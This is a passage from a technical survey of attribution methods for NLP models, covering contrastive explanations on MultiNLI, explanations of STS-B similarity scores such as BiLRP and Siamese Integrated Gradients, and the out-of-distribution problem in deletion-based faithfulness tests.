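When explanations are scored as separate tokens, most methods do about as well as random selection, so a score in the high seventies means little here. Scoring the pairs separates the methods much more clearly. Span pairs based on attention reach 57.4, compared with 33.8 for random span pairs, while those based on Shapley values do worse than random. With BART, span pairs beat random selection on both measures for all three ways of computing scores.

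Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first model's labels, with the explanation marked in its input. Span pairs helped most in nine of the 12 comparisons, by up to 7.9 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall). Span pairs therefore seem useful for predicting a model's output, even though single tokens do better on comprehensiveness.

### Entailment rather than neutral

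A word may matter because it helps one class beat another. Suppose that deleting one word from a MultiNLI pair changes the logits like this (invented numbers):

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Word deleted | 1.8 | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0 |

Deleting the word flips the decision, even though an explanation of the entailment logit gives the word a score of only 0.2. Entailment led neutral by 0.5 before the deletion and trails it by 0.8 afterward, mostly because the deletion raises the neutral logit.

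The remedy is to explain the lead. Write $z_E$ and $z_N$ for the logits of entailment and neutral, and $a_i^E$ and $a_i^N$ for the word's scores for each. Then

$$a_i^{E-N} = \bigl[z_E(x)-z_N(x)\bigr] - \bigl[z_E(x\setminus i)-z_N(x\setminus i)\bigr] = a_i^E - a_i^N$$

which here is 0.5 − (−0.8) = 0.2 − (−1.1) = 1.3. This is a contrastive attribution, a score for how much a word favours one class over a named alternative. For entailment rather than contradiction, the same word scores only 0.2. As with the log-odds for two classes, anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out.

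The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, so it leaves out the third class. In this example, the probability of entailment falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and its log-odds against the other two classes combined fall by 1.25. A reader can tell from either change that the word matters, but not which class gained probability.

Subtracting one class's scores from another's also works for Shapley values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, because each method's scores for the difference between two outputs equal the difference between its scores for those outputs. It also works for DecompX, in which Modarressi and colleagues divide even the model's bias terms (constants added whatever the input) among the tokens, so that the contributions to each class add up to its logit. The differences between the entailment and neutral contributions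 then add up to the lead of 0.5.

When using the length of the gradient, the order of the calculation matters. If a token's gradient is (3, 0) for entailment and (0, 3) for neutral, both lengths are 3 and subtracting them gives zero. Subtracting the gradients first gives (3, −3), with a length of about 4.2. Only the second calculation shows that the token strongly affects the choice between entailment and neutral.

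Philosophers and social scientists had described explanation this way long before. They call the event to be explained the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this with Elmo, who drank water "because he was thirsty". Thirst explains why he drank water instead of nothing, but not why he drank water instead of tea.

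The researcher therefore has to choose the foil. A natural choice is the class with the second-highest logit when the prediction is correct, and the right label when it is wrong. MultiNLI has only two possible foils for each prediction, so the researcher can also report both.

A contrastive explanation differs from a counterfactual one, which *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) describes as exploring how to modify the input so that the foil becomes more likely. In the example, deleting the word provides both kinds of explanation. If the word's contrastive score had been 0.3, it would still have been evidence for entailment over neutral, but deleting it would not have changed the label.

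*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a RoBERTa model with 90.1% accuracy on mismatched MultiNLI pairs. In such a model, each logit is the dot product of the final vector $h$ and a row of weights, $w_E$ for entailment and $w_N$ for neutral. Entailment's lead over neutral is therefore $(w_E - w_N)\cdot h$. The method keeps only the part of $h$ that lies along the direction $w_E - w_N$, because the rest doesn't affect the lead.

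The fact's share is its probability divided by the combined probability of fact and foil. The effect of changing the input or the vector is the difference between the share before and after the change. With neutral as the foil, deleting the word lowers the share from 0.62 to 0.31, an effect of 0.31. With contradiction as the foil, the effect is 0.01.

One feature they studied is the overlap between the two sentences. In 5.7% of the MultiNLI validation pairs, every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. About 64% of these pairs are entailments, 30% contradictions and 7% neutral. Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about overlap from the model's final vector and measured the effect on predictions of entailment. It was 0.433 against neutral but only 0.006 against contradiction. Overlap helped the model to rule out "neutral", and an ordinary explanation of "entailment"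 would have missed that distinction. (Their technique removes only information that a linear classifier can detect in the last layer, so the small second number doesn't prove that overlap plays no part earlier in the network.)

Negation had a different pattern. When the researchers rewrote 180 hypotheses to include a negation word without changing the meaning, the negation word acted as evidence for contradiction, with an effect of 0.195 against entailment and 0.051 against neutral.

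They also looked at individual mistakes on SNLI, masking each word and each two-word phrase of the hypothesis in turn. In most of the examples they print, the explanation without a named foil highlighted the same words as the explanation for one particular foil. An ordinary attribution may therefore explain why the model chose its label over one specific alternative, without indicating which alternative. There are too few examples to show how often this happens.

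### Which output, and how to combine the numbers

Which method seems best also depends on which output is explained and how the numbers for each word's embedding are combined into one score. In 2022, Kerem Zaman and Yonatan Belinkov tested both choices on entailment in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They explained either the score of the predicted class or the loss, and combined the numbers for each word by taking either their mean or the length of the vector they form. Only the mean can be negative.

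One study tested faithfulness partly by comparing explanations across translations, which doesn't require deleting words from the input. It fine-tuned two multilingual models on the English MultiNLI data, then explained their predictions for English pairs and for the same pairs in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. Software matched the words across languages, so that the score for "8pm" could be compared with the combined score for the German "20" and "Uhr". The study took a high rank correlation between the two sets of scores as a sign of faithfulness, on the principle that similar inputs should have similar explanations.

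These are their results when explaining the predicted class. The last column comes from other models, which they tested on the human highlights in e-SNLI:

| Method | Combined by | Correlation across languages | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input X Gradient | Mean | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.40 |
| Input X Gradient | Length | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mean | 0.19 | 0.304 | 0.47 |
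| Integrated Gradients | Length | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.63 |
| Layer Activation | Length | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.44 |
| Leave-one-out | – | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.55 |
| Shapley, by sampling | – | 0.23 | 0.291 | 0.52 |
| LIME | – | 0.04 | 0.297 | 0.41 |

Changing the mean to the length moves Input X Gradient from near the bottom of the correlation column to the top. Researchers who used only the mean would have dismissed a method that they would have recommended if they had used only the length.

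Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient methods are usually more faithful and plausible than methods that remove words. Part of that advantage may come from dropping the sign of the scores. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME all produce signed scores, and their correlations of 0.04 to 0.23 are no worse than those of the two gradient methods when these also keep the sign. Human highlights are unsigned too, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class goes to the bottom of a signed ranking even if a person marked it.

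The translation test also has a weakness, because a method can be consistent across languages without explaining the decision. Layer Activation reads off the numbers inside one layer, so its scores are the same whichever output the user wants to explain, yet it has the second-highest correlation. The principle behind the test supports rejecting a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs, but consistency does not show that a method is faithful.

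The choice of output had smaller and less consistent effects. Explaining the loss instead of the predicted class raised the correlation for leave-one-out from 0.15 to 0.20 but lowered its agreement with the highlights from 0.55 to 0.48. Shapley values showed the same pattern. The choice made almost no difference for the length of the plain gradient. This makes sense if the class score is a probability, because the gradient of the loss for a correct prediction is then a rescaled gradient of that probability, and rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the words.

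Neither output includes a foil, so the study does not show how well contrastive scores would have performed. Its models predate 2022, but the choice of output also mattered in Delaunay's 2026 audit.

### The answer span in QNLI

In QNLI, the evidence for "contains the answer" seems easier to locate, because a researcher can look up the question and sentence in SQuAD and mark the words that answer the question. For the earlier question about when the library opened, the answer span is "1911". The researcher could then count how often the word with the highest attribution score falls within the span.

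This count covers only half the dataset, since a sentence without the answer has no answer span. It also leaves out some of the evidence a human reader uses to accept "1911", such as the word "opened", which connects the year to the question.

We can learn even less about the classifier from the span, which isn't used in training. The label can be partly predicted without locating an answer. Wang and colleagues tested a simple system in 2018 that represents each text by the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. It scored 62.5% on the validation pairs, where guessing scores about 50%. An attribution for such a model could be faithful even if it missed the span.

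An attribution can also hit the span when the model is taking a shortcut. Imagine one classifier that accepts any sentence with a year if the question begins with "When", and another that also checks whether the sentence describes the right event. "1911" could be the top word for both. Editing the sentence tells more about them:

| Sentence | Contains the answer? | Accepts any year | Checks the event too |
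|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opened its doors to readers in 1911" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The library opened its doors to readers in 1925" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The library opened its doors to readers with a ceremony" | No | No | No |
| "The library closed its doors to readers in 1911" | No | Yes | No |

Changing the year does not change either classifier's output, because the task is to judge whether an answer is present, not whether it is true. Removing the year changes both outputs, which confirms that both classifiers use it. The classifiers' outputs differ only on the last sentence, where "closed" replaces "opened" outside the answer span.

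## Explaining a similarity score

An STS-B model gives a pair of sentences a similarity score, such as 4.0. Because there is no alternative class to contrast with the prediction, an explanation has to compare the score with a reference value. It also has to account for words that lower the score as well as words that raise it.

### Why 4.0 rather than what?

Take the sentences "The dog is sleeping" and "The black dog is sleeping outside". Suppose that a model gives the pair 4.0 on the scale from 0 to 5, and that removing a word from the second sentence changes the score like this (the numbers are invented):

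| Word removed | New score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| "sleeping" | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| "black" | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| "outside" | 4.7 | −0.7 |

Removing "dog" lowers the similarity score by 1.9 points on the scale that the human raters used, whereas a change of 1.9 units in a logit means little to most people. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, treat this unit as one of two main differences between explaining regression and explaining classification. Having a unit makes completeness more important, because a reader who sees contributions in points will expect them to add up. That favours Shapley values and Integrated Gradients over gradient lengths.

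A similarity score also lacks the natural reference value that a two-class classifier has at log-odds of zero, where the decision changes. The explanation therefore depends on which value the score is compared with. What the sentences share, mainly "dog" and "sleeping", explains why the score is 4.0 rather than 0. If the question is why it is 4.0 rather than 5, the answer is the words that separate them, "outside" and "black". Letzgus and colleagues argue that users should name the reference value as part of their question. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) similarly separates the question of why an output is above 0 from the question of why it is above 50.

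To explain a similarity score relative to a reference value, the researcher can choose a baseline input that receives that value from the model. Subtracting the reference from the model's output doesn't change the explanation, because leave-one-out, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all depend on differences between outputs, and the constant cancels out. For a reference of 5, the baseline could be a pair in which the second sentence is a copy of the first. If the model gives that pair exactly 5.0, adding "black" and "outside" in both possible orders gives Shapley values of −0.25 and −0.75, which sum to the one-point drop from the baseline. "Dog" and "sleeping" get values of zero because the baseline contains them too.

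A second option is to ignore everything below the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which one person bids 1,100, another bids 900, and the higher bid wins. Measured from zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450, since either bidder alone would have paid a good price. But if the seller would have refused anything under 1,000, only the last 100 needs explaining. Treating every price below 1,000 as 1,000 gives the first bidder 100 and the second nothing. To explain why a pair of sentences scored 4 rather than 3, a researcher could likewise treat every score below 3 as a 3. This works only if the reference lies between the baseline's score and the actual one, and the cut-off can slightly distort the explanation.

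Changing the reference value is not enough for methods that trace the score back through the network, because it only alters a constant in the last layer, which these methods do not explain. Letzgus and colleagues therefore retrain the network around the reference value or rewrite its last layers.

### Putting two models on one scale

Models for STS-B come in two designs. A cross-encoder processes both sentences together and outputs a score. A bi-encoder turns each sentence into a separate vector and then compares the two, usually by their cosine, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

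In *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures*, Herbold (2023) tested a RoBERTa cross-encoder and a bi-encoder on the STS-B test pairs. The cross-encoder's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the human scores, compared with 0.83 for the bi-encoder's. The cross-encoder had an advantage because only it had been trained on STS-B. The bi-encoder scored most pairs too high, but such a shift doesn't affect correlation.

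It also ignores scale, so the raw changes from two STS-B models can't be compared directly. A simple remedy is to divide every change by the standard deviation $s_f$ of the model's outputs over a fixed set of examples, such as the 1,500 validation pairs:

$$\Delta = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus T)}{s_f}$$

Suppose one model's output is always 0.4 plus a tenth of another's. A deletion that lowers the first output by 0.1 then lowers the second by a full point. If the standard deviations of the two models' outputs are 0.15 and 1.5, dividing each change by its model's standard deviation gives 0.67 for both. To express a change in points on the human scale, the researcher can fit a straight line that predicts human scores from the model's outputs and multiply the raw change by the line's slope.

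The shift of 0.4 cancels out when calculating any change in score, but it still matters when choosing a reference. If an output of 0 means "nothing in common" for one model, the corresponding output for the other is 0.4.

Dividing by a single number corrects only linear differences. The Spearman correlation does not change under any transformation that preserves the pairs' order. If a bi-encoder compresses all close matches between 0.9 and 1.0, a change of 0.05 means much more there than it does around 0.5. Converting each output to its rank among the validation pairs would help, but the contributions would then no longer be in points.

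### Deletion tests with a sign

Comprehensiveness counts a fall in the output as success, so it misjudges attributions to words that lower the similarity score. Deleting "outside", for example, raises the score from 4.0 to 4.7. An attribution of −0.7 to this word captures the effect of deleting it exactly, but receives a comprehensiveness of −0.7 and appears to have failed. Using the absolute size of the change would avoid this, but an attribution with the wrong sign would then score just as well.

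A fairer test treats the two directions separately. Let $T^+$ contain the words with the largest positive scores and $T^-$ those with the largest negative scores. Then

$$\text{fall} = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus T^+)}{s_f}, \qquad \text{rise} = \frac{f(x \setminus T^-) - f(x)}{s_f}$$

and higher is better for both. Removing "black" and "outside" leaves two identical sentences, so the score rises by one point before normalisation. An attribution that had every sign reversed would predict a fall and get −1. Some pairs have no words with negative scores, so researchers should report how many pairs each average covers, along with the result for random words.

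There doesn't seem to be a standard word-removal test for explanations of similarity scores. *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as suitable only for classification. The formulas for both metrics need the probability of a class, but it is also possible to remove words and measure the effect on a similarity score.

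Sentence pairs cause another problem because a researcher can delete a shared word from one sentence or from both. Removing "dog" from the second sentence lowers the score to 2.1, since "dog" in the first now has no match. Removing it from both might leave the score at 3.8 (another invented number), because neither sentence then has an unmatched "dog". A researcher who deleted shared words only from both sentences at once might conclude that "dog" hardly matters.

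The interaction formula for "open" and "closed" also applies here. If the score is 2.0 when "dog" remains only in the second sentence, the interaction between the two occurrences is 4.0 − 2.1 − 2.0 + 3.8 = 3.7 points, which indicates a strong match.

Deleting every word from both sentences gives the highest possible similarity score, because a bi-encoder gives two empty inputs the same vector and their cosine is therefore 1. As a result, a deletion curve that removes words from both sentences can fall at first and then rise to 1. A sufficiency test can go wrong in the same way, because keeping only "the" in each sentence also gives a score of 1.

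Methods such as LIME fit a simple model to the original one. When the original model's output is a number, researchers can check how much of its variation the simple model accounts for before they delete any words. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for models that mark school essays. Before calculating SHAP values, they used 61 measurable features of the writing to predict each model's marks and found that the simpler models accounted for 81% to 95% of the variation. If the fit is poor, the importance scores describe the simple model better than the original.

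### Splitting a dot product into word pairs

All the earlier methods apply directly to a cross-encoder, but single-word scores still don't show which words the model compares. A bi-encoder turns each sentence into a vector separately, then compares the two vectors. If it compares them with a dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results, the score divides exactly into contributions from pairs of words.

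Suppose that a very simple bi-encoder adds up its word vectors. Sentence A is "good film", with (0, 1) for "good" and (2, 0) for "film". Sentence B is "bad film", with (0, −1) for "bad" and the same (2, 0) for "film". All the numbers are invented. The sentence vectors are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their dot product is 4 − 1 = 3. Taking the dot product of each word in A with each word in B gives the parts:

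| | "film" in B | "bad" in B |
|---|---|---|
| "film" in A | 4 | 0 |
| "good" in A | 0 | −1 |

The four parts add up to 3. The −1 comes from pairing "good" with "bad". If B had also contained "good", the word would have contributed +1, so "good" isn't a negative word for this model.

Leave-one-out gives 4 to each "film" and −1 to both "good" and "bad". These scores add up to 6, twice the similarity, because each pair's score is counted once for each of its two words. Shapley values add up to the similarity itself, but they split each pair's score equally between its words, giving 2 to each "film" and −0.5 to both "good" and "bad". Neither set of word scores shows that "good" conflicts with "bad" and not with "film". This is why Opitz, Möller and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) that similarity models need methods that score pairs.

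The layers of a real bi-encoder mix information from different words, so a table made from the final vectors shows which positions match, but not which words in the original sentence produced the match. To identify those words, a method has to trace the contributions back through the network.

### Two backward passes for every dimension

BiLRP does this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it for scores that are dot products. Let $\phi_m(x)$ be the $m$-th number in the vector for sentence $x$, and let $h$ be the length of the vector. For every $m$, the method does three things:

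1. It traces $\phi_m(x)$ back to the words of the first sentence.
2. It traces $\phi_m(x')$ back to the words of the second sentence.
3. It multiplies every word score from the first sentence by every word score from the second, which gives a table.

Adding up the tables gives the explanation:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x) \otimes \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')$$

where $\otimes$ stands for the multiplication in the third step. In the film example, the first dimension has scores of 2 for "film" in A and 2 for "film" in B, which contribute the 4. The second has 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", which contribute the −1. If the word scores for each dimension add up to the number being traced, the entries of the final table add up to the similarity score.

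*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) adapts the method to BERT and similar models. When tracing a score back through the network, this version treats the attention weights and the quantity by which each layer rescales its vectors as fixed numbers. The contributions still don't add up exactly to the score, because the constants inside the network are given no share of it.

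The method needs a backward pass for every dimension of each sentence's vector. With 768 dimensions, that makes 1,536 passes for one pair, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on one graphics card. Researchers can save the results for a sentence and reuse them if it appears in another pair.

### Integrated Gradients for two sentences

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients to bi-encoders, which they call Siamese because the same network reads both sentences. Let $a$ and $b$ be the inputs and $r$ a reference input, such as a row of padding tokens (the blanks that fill unused space). Their formula is

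$$f(a,b) - f(a,r) - f(r,b) + f(r,r) = \sum_{i,j} (a-r)_i\,\bigl(J_a^{\top}J_b\bigr)_{ij}\,(b-r)_j$$

The left side is the interaction formula again, with whole sentences in place of single words. On the right, $J_a$ is a table of how fast each number in the sentence vector changes with each number in the input. As in ordinary Integrated Gradients, these rates are averaged along a straight line from the reference to the actual input. Summing over the numbers that belong to each token gives one score for every pair of tokens.

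The scores add up to the left side, which equals the similarity only if every pair that includes the reference has a similarity of zero. This isn't true of ordinary encoders, so Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's vector from every sentence vector, which makes the reference a vector of zeros. This changes the model's similarity scores, so they have to fine-tune it again.

The vector of zeros is incompatible with the cosine. If $u$ and $v$ are the two sentence vectors, their cosine is

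$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and a vector of zeros has length 0, so the formula would divide by zero. Möller and colleagues replaced the cosine with the plain dot product.

Dividing a table of dot products by the two lengths gives parts that add up to the cosine, but the parts don't always show how much the cosine would change if a word were removed. In the film example, both lengths are $\sqrt{5}$, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6 and the parts are 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.2. Removing "good" takes away the −0.2, but it also shortens the vector for A, so the cosine rises by 0.29 to 0.89, rather than by 0.2.

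A word can lower the cosine even when its dot product with every word in the other sentence is zero. Suppose that A also contains "Danish", with the vector (0, 0, 2), and that no word in B has a component in that third direction. "Danish" then adds nothing to the dot product of the two sentences, but it raises the length of A from 2.24 to 3, so the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.45. In STS-B, many details appear in only one of the two sentences, and a table of word pairs would not show this effect.

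The changes to the model also reduce its accuracy somewhat. Möller and colleagues fine-tuned five models on STS-B with and without them. The best adjusted model reached a Spearman correlation of 85.9 (out of 100), against 87.6 for its ordinary version, a drop they call modest. But both figures use the cosine to score the pairs, while the attributions explain the dot product. With the dot product, the adjusted model reached 82.6, so the exact explanations apply to a noticeably weaker similarity measure. Opitz and colleagues describe a later version of the method that gives approximate attributions for unmodified models.

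There is also a practical limit on how far back the method can go. For the best model, 50 steps were enough to explain the score in terms of the token vectors at layer 9, with an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps. Closer to the words, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps, the most that Möller and colleagues could run. The attributions for this model therefore belong to vectors that already mix information from several words. (A RoBERTa model did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input.)

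Across 1,000 STS-B test pairs, 38% of the token-pair scores at layer 11 were negative. In one pair, "poorly" reversed the meaning of one sentence and lowered its similarity to the other. At the output, about 95% of the scores were positive, so a table made from the final vectors would hide most of the conflicts between tokens.

A short list of top token pairs was also unreliable. The top 5% of pairs added up to 77% of the similarity score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring it below 5 points. Showing only the few strongest pairs may therefore leave out most of what determined the score.

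Möller and colleagues call their attributions provably correct because the attributions sum to the prediction. As with ordinary Integrated Gradients, this can be true even when the method has divided the prediction incorrectly.

### Tests on STS-B

Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP in two ways. They first trained a BERT model to count the nouns that appear in both sentences of an STS-B pair, and it did this well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 on the test pairs. A good explanation of this model should therefore highlight links between identical nouns and little else. BiLRP scored 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement with those links. A table of dot products between token vectors scored 0.67, and a two-sentence version of gradient times input scored 0.62. Counting shared nouns is much simpler than judging similarity, but it tests whether a method links the right words across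 the two sentences.

Their second experiment used ordinary similarity models and all 1,379 STS-B test pairs. They added up each token's pair scores to get a single ranking for each sentence. Starting with a blank sentence, they restored the tokens in that order, 4% at a time, and measured how far the sentence's vector was from its original position. If the important tokens come first, the distance shrinks quickly and the area under the curve is small:

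| Model | Random order | Token vectors | Gradient times input for pairs | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP was significantly better than the other methods for all four models. Its advantage over a random order ranged from 24% for BERT to 7% for SGPT, a GPT-type model. The two simpler methods were barely distinguishable from random on most models.

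Although this experiment is called a test of similarity explanations, each curve compares an incomplete sentence with its own complete version and leaves out the other sentence in the pair. Reducing the pair scores to one ranking also discards the information about which words match. The result is useful evidence that BiLRP finds tokens that shape a sentence's vector, but it doesn't show that BiLRP finds the word pairs that raised or lowered the similarity score.

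Vasileiou and Eberle also summed the BiLRP scores by part of speech over the whole test set. In a BERT model that averaged its token vectors and had not been trained on similarity, the strongest link was between the end-of-sentence markers. Every sentence has such a marker, so a match between two of them is no evidence of similar meaning. This model's Spearman correlation with human scores was only 47.3. In SBERT, which was trained on similarity and reached 84.7, links between nouns were among the strongest and the link between markers was much weaker.

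The profile doesn't explain accuracy, however, because two models can rely on nouns to a similar extent but differ greatly in how well they match them. SBERT's pattern resembled that of another untrained BERT model, which took its sentence vector from a single marker and had a correlation of only 20.3.

There is little evidence for STS-B compared with classification, where Chan and colleagues and Delaunay each ran several deletion tests on the same attributions. In 2025, Opitz and colleagues identified only two lines of work on attribution for text similarity, BiLRP and the extension of Integrated Gradients. Möller and colleagues checked whether the pair scores added up to the similarity score, and Vasileiou and Eberle measured how sentence vectors moved. A more direct test would break the strongest word pairs in ordinary STS-B examples and record how far the similarity score falls, then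 break the most negative pairs and see whether it rises.

### What people say makes sentences similar

STS-B gives only a score for each sentence pair, although one human study of attributions includes it. Researchers have to use other datasets for details of what people consider similar or different. They can use these to test whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to a model.

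Interpretable STS is the closest match to a table of word pairs. In *Why do you say they are similar?*, Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues (2016) built it from 756 pairs of headlines and 750 pairs of image captions. Annotators divided each sentence into short phrases, linked corresponding phrases, and gave each link a type and a score of up to 5. For example, in the pair "12 killed in bus accident in Pakistan" and "10 killed in road accident in NW Pakistan", the two uses of "killed" are equivalent and score 5. "12" and "10" are similar and score 4, while "in bus accident" is more specific than "in road accident" and also scores 4.

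More than half of the dataset's 4,077 links connect equivalent phrases and only 22 connect opposites, so the dataset is little help in testing negative attributions. Two annotators independently labeled 20 sentence pairs, which is enough for only a rough estimate of agreement. They agreed closely on which phrases to link (0.91 for headlines and 1.00 for captions) but less on the type and score together (0.74 and 0.77).

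Comparing these links with an attribution requires a reference value. The link between "12" and "10" helps to explain why the headlines score more than 0, which would fit a positive attribution, but also why they score less than 5, which would fit a negative one.

The benchmark from Wang and colleagues at Baidu has an English task called "semantic textual similarity", but it is a classification task whose examples are pairs of Quora questions labeled "same" or "different". The benchmark has 2,248 original examples paired with altered versions. People marked 50.4% of the words as evidence in the similarity task, compared with 20.1% in the sentiment task.

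People marked half the words and each method selected about half, so even a random selection would score around 50 on F1. For a RoBERTa model, Integrated Gradients scored 52.9, LIME 58.7 and attention 66.5. Although attention agreed best with people, deleting the words it selected affected the model least. Its comprehensiveness was 0.337, the lowest of the three, while LIME's was the highest at 0.509.

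In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) concentrate on differences in meaning. They first considered data from the 2016 round of the Interpretable STS competition but found only 109 of its 2,929 pairs usable. The label "similar" covered phrases such as "a woman" and "a man", which they wanted to count as different. They built a dataset of 1,000 sentence pairs by having a language model rewrite parts of sentences and checking the results by hand. It contains 1,296 pairs of phrases, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. In one sentence pair, "restored" becomes "destroyed" and "1980s" becomes "eighties", but only the first change counts as a difference.

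Six people re-annotated 100 of the examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement averaged 0.87 on whether two phrases differed in meaning and 0.74 on where the phrases began and ended.

Lozano and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain a bi-encoder's dissimilarity score for each pair, then selected the words whose scores exceeded a threshold. They also tried a method that replaces words instead of deleting them. For example, if "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill" have a similarity of 0.6, copying "the bird flies" into the second sentence makes the two identical and raises the similarity to 1.0. The method attributes the gain of 0.4 to the replaced words. This explains why the score wasn't higher, and the altered sentence remains fluent.

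The replacement method found the human-marked differences better than LIME and SHAP did. Large language models and models trained for the task did better still, but Lozano and colleagues describe the overall results as low. A low result for LIME and SHAP could mean that the attribution missed words that lowered the similarity score, or that the bi-encoder treated "restored" and "destroyed" as nearly the same. In the second case, a faithful attribution would have given those words no special weight.

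## Why deletion tests can rank methods wrongly

A deletion test can leave a sentence with half its words missing. This input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and the model may react to its strangeness as well as to the lost evidence. For example, a test might reduce the review about "a substantial arc of change" to "a arc change doesn't any". If the probability of "negative" falls, the missing words may have been evidence for that label, or the classifier may be reacting to the garbled text.

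### What training leaves undecided

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the clearest version of this objection to Hooker et al. (2019) but find it incomplete. They argue that when replacing words changes a single trained model's output, the replacement is clearly the cause. In their view, asking how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on sentences with words replaced is asking about a different model.

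Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. But on inputs that the data never covered, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the model's random initialization and training settings.

They imagine a BERT classifier trained on a dictionary of single words, each labelled positive or negative. To explain a prediction by masking, one compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two training runs produce models that both give "dreadful" a 0.98 probability of being negative. If the first model gives the lone mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.95, the importance of "dreadful" is 0.48 in the first and 0.03 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

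Deletion tests can rank methods wrongly because different methods remove different words, and some deletions damage the grammar more than others. Taking "dull" out of "a dull film that never ends" leaves a fluent phrase, while taking out "film" leaves "a dull that never ends". A method that ranks "film" first could therefore score well for breaking the grammar.

The way a test removes words also matters. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2 and SNLI, with ten random seeds each, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They did this in five ways:

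- blocking attention to the removed tokens, so that no other token could draw on them;
- replacing them with mask markers;
- deleting them outright;
- setting their embeddings to zero;
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model proposed for the gaps.

Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy must come from the replacement. Blocking attention and using mask markers lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask markers did, and outright deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option. That gap may not be due to strange input, since a fluent replacement such as "superb" can supply false evidence.

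These results favour mask markers for BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to fill them in during pretraining. The results may not apply to other models, since mask markers seemed to disturb the newer classifier in Delaunay's 2026 audit.

SST-2 classifiers trained on phrases may be less affected by deletion, because their training data already includes tens of thousands of fragments. This is an inference, and any benefit is likely to be partial. The fragments are grammatical phrases rather than the scattered words a deletion test leaves, and they contain no mask markers or zero embeddings. The two-class training set also seems to leave out neutral phrases, which resemble what remains after a test has removed every word that carries sentiment.

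Hase and colleagues list the larger SST-2 training set of 67,349 examples in their data description. If they used it for this experiment, training on phrases did not make zero embeddings harmless. A direct test would be to train the same model once on the 6,920 full sentences and once on the larger set, remove the same random words from the validation sentences, and compare the drops in accuracy.

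### Training a model to expect missing words

One fix is to train on damaged inputs too. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, which removes the words that an attribution ranks highest from both the training and test data, then trains a new model on the reduced training data. If accuracy falls sharply, the attribution found words that mattered.

However, ROAR tests a retrained model, not the original. Suppose the original relied on "dull" in "dull and tedious", and an attribution correctly ranks "dull" first. Once "dull" is removed, the new model can learn to use "tedious" and do just as well, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hase and colleagues also point out that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations at once and cannot evaluate the explanation of a single prediction. They raise a related objection to EVAL-X, which trains a second model solely to evaluate explanations, because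 that model may respond differently from the one being explained.

Their alternative, Counterfactual Training, changes how the model is trained. Each training example appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. A remnant such as "the film" is labelled positive about as often as negative, so a model that often sees it should learn to give both labels similar probabilities. In this way, the model learns from data how to treat missing words.

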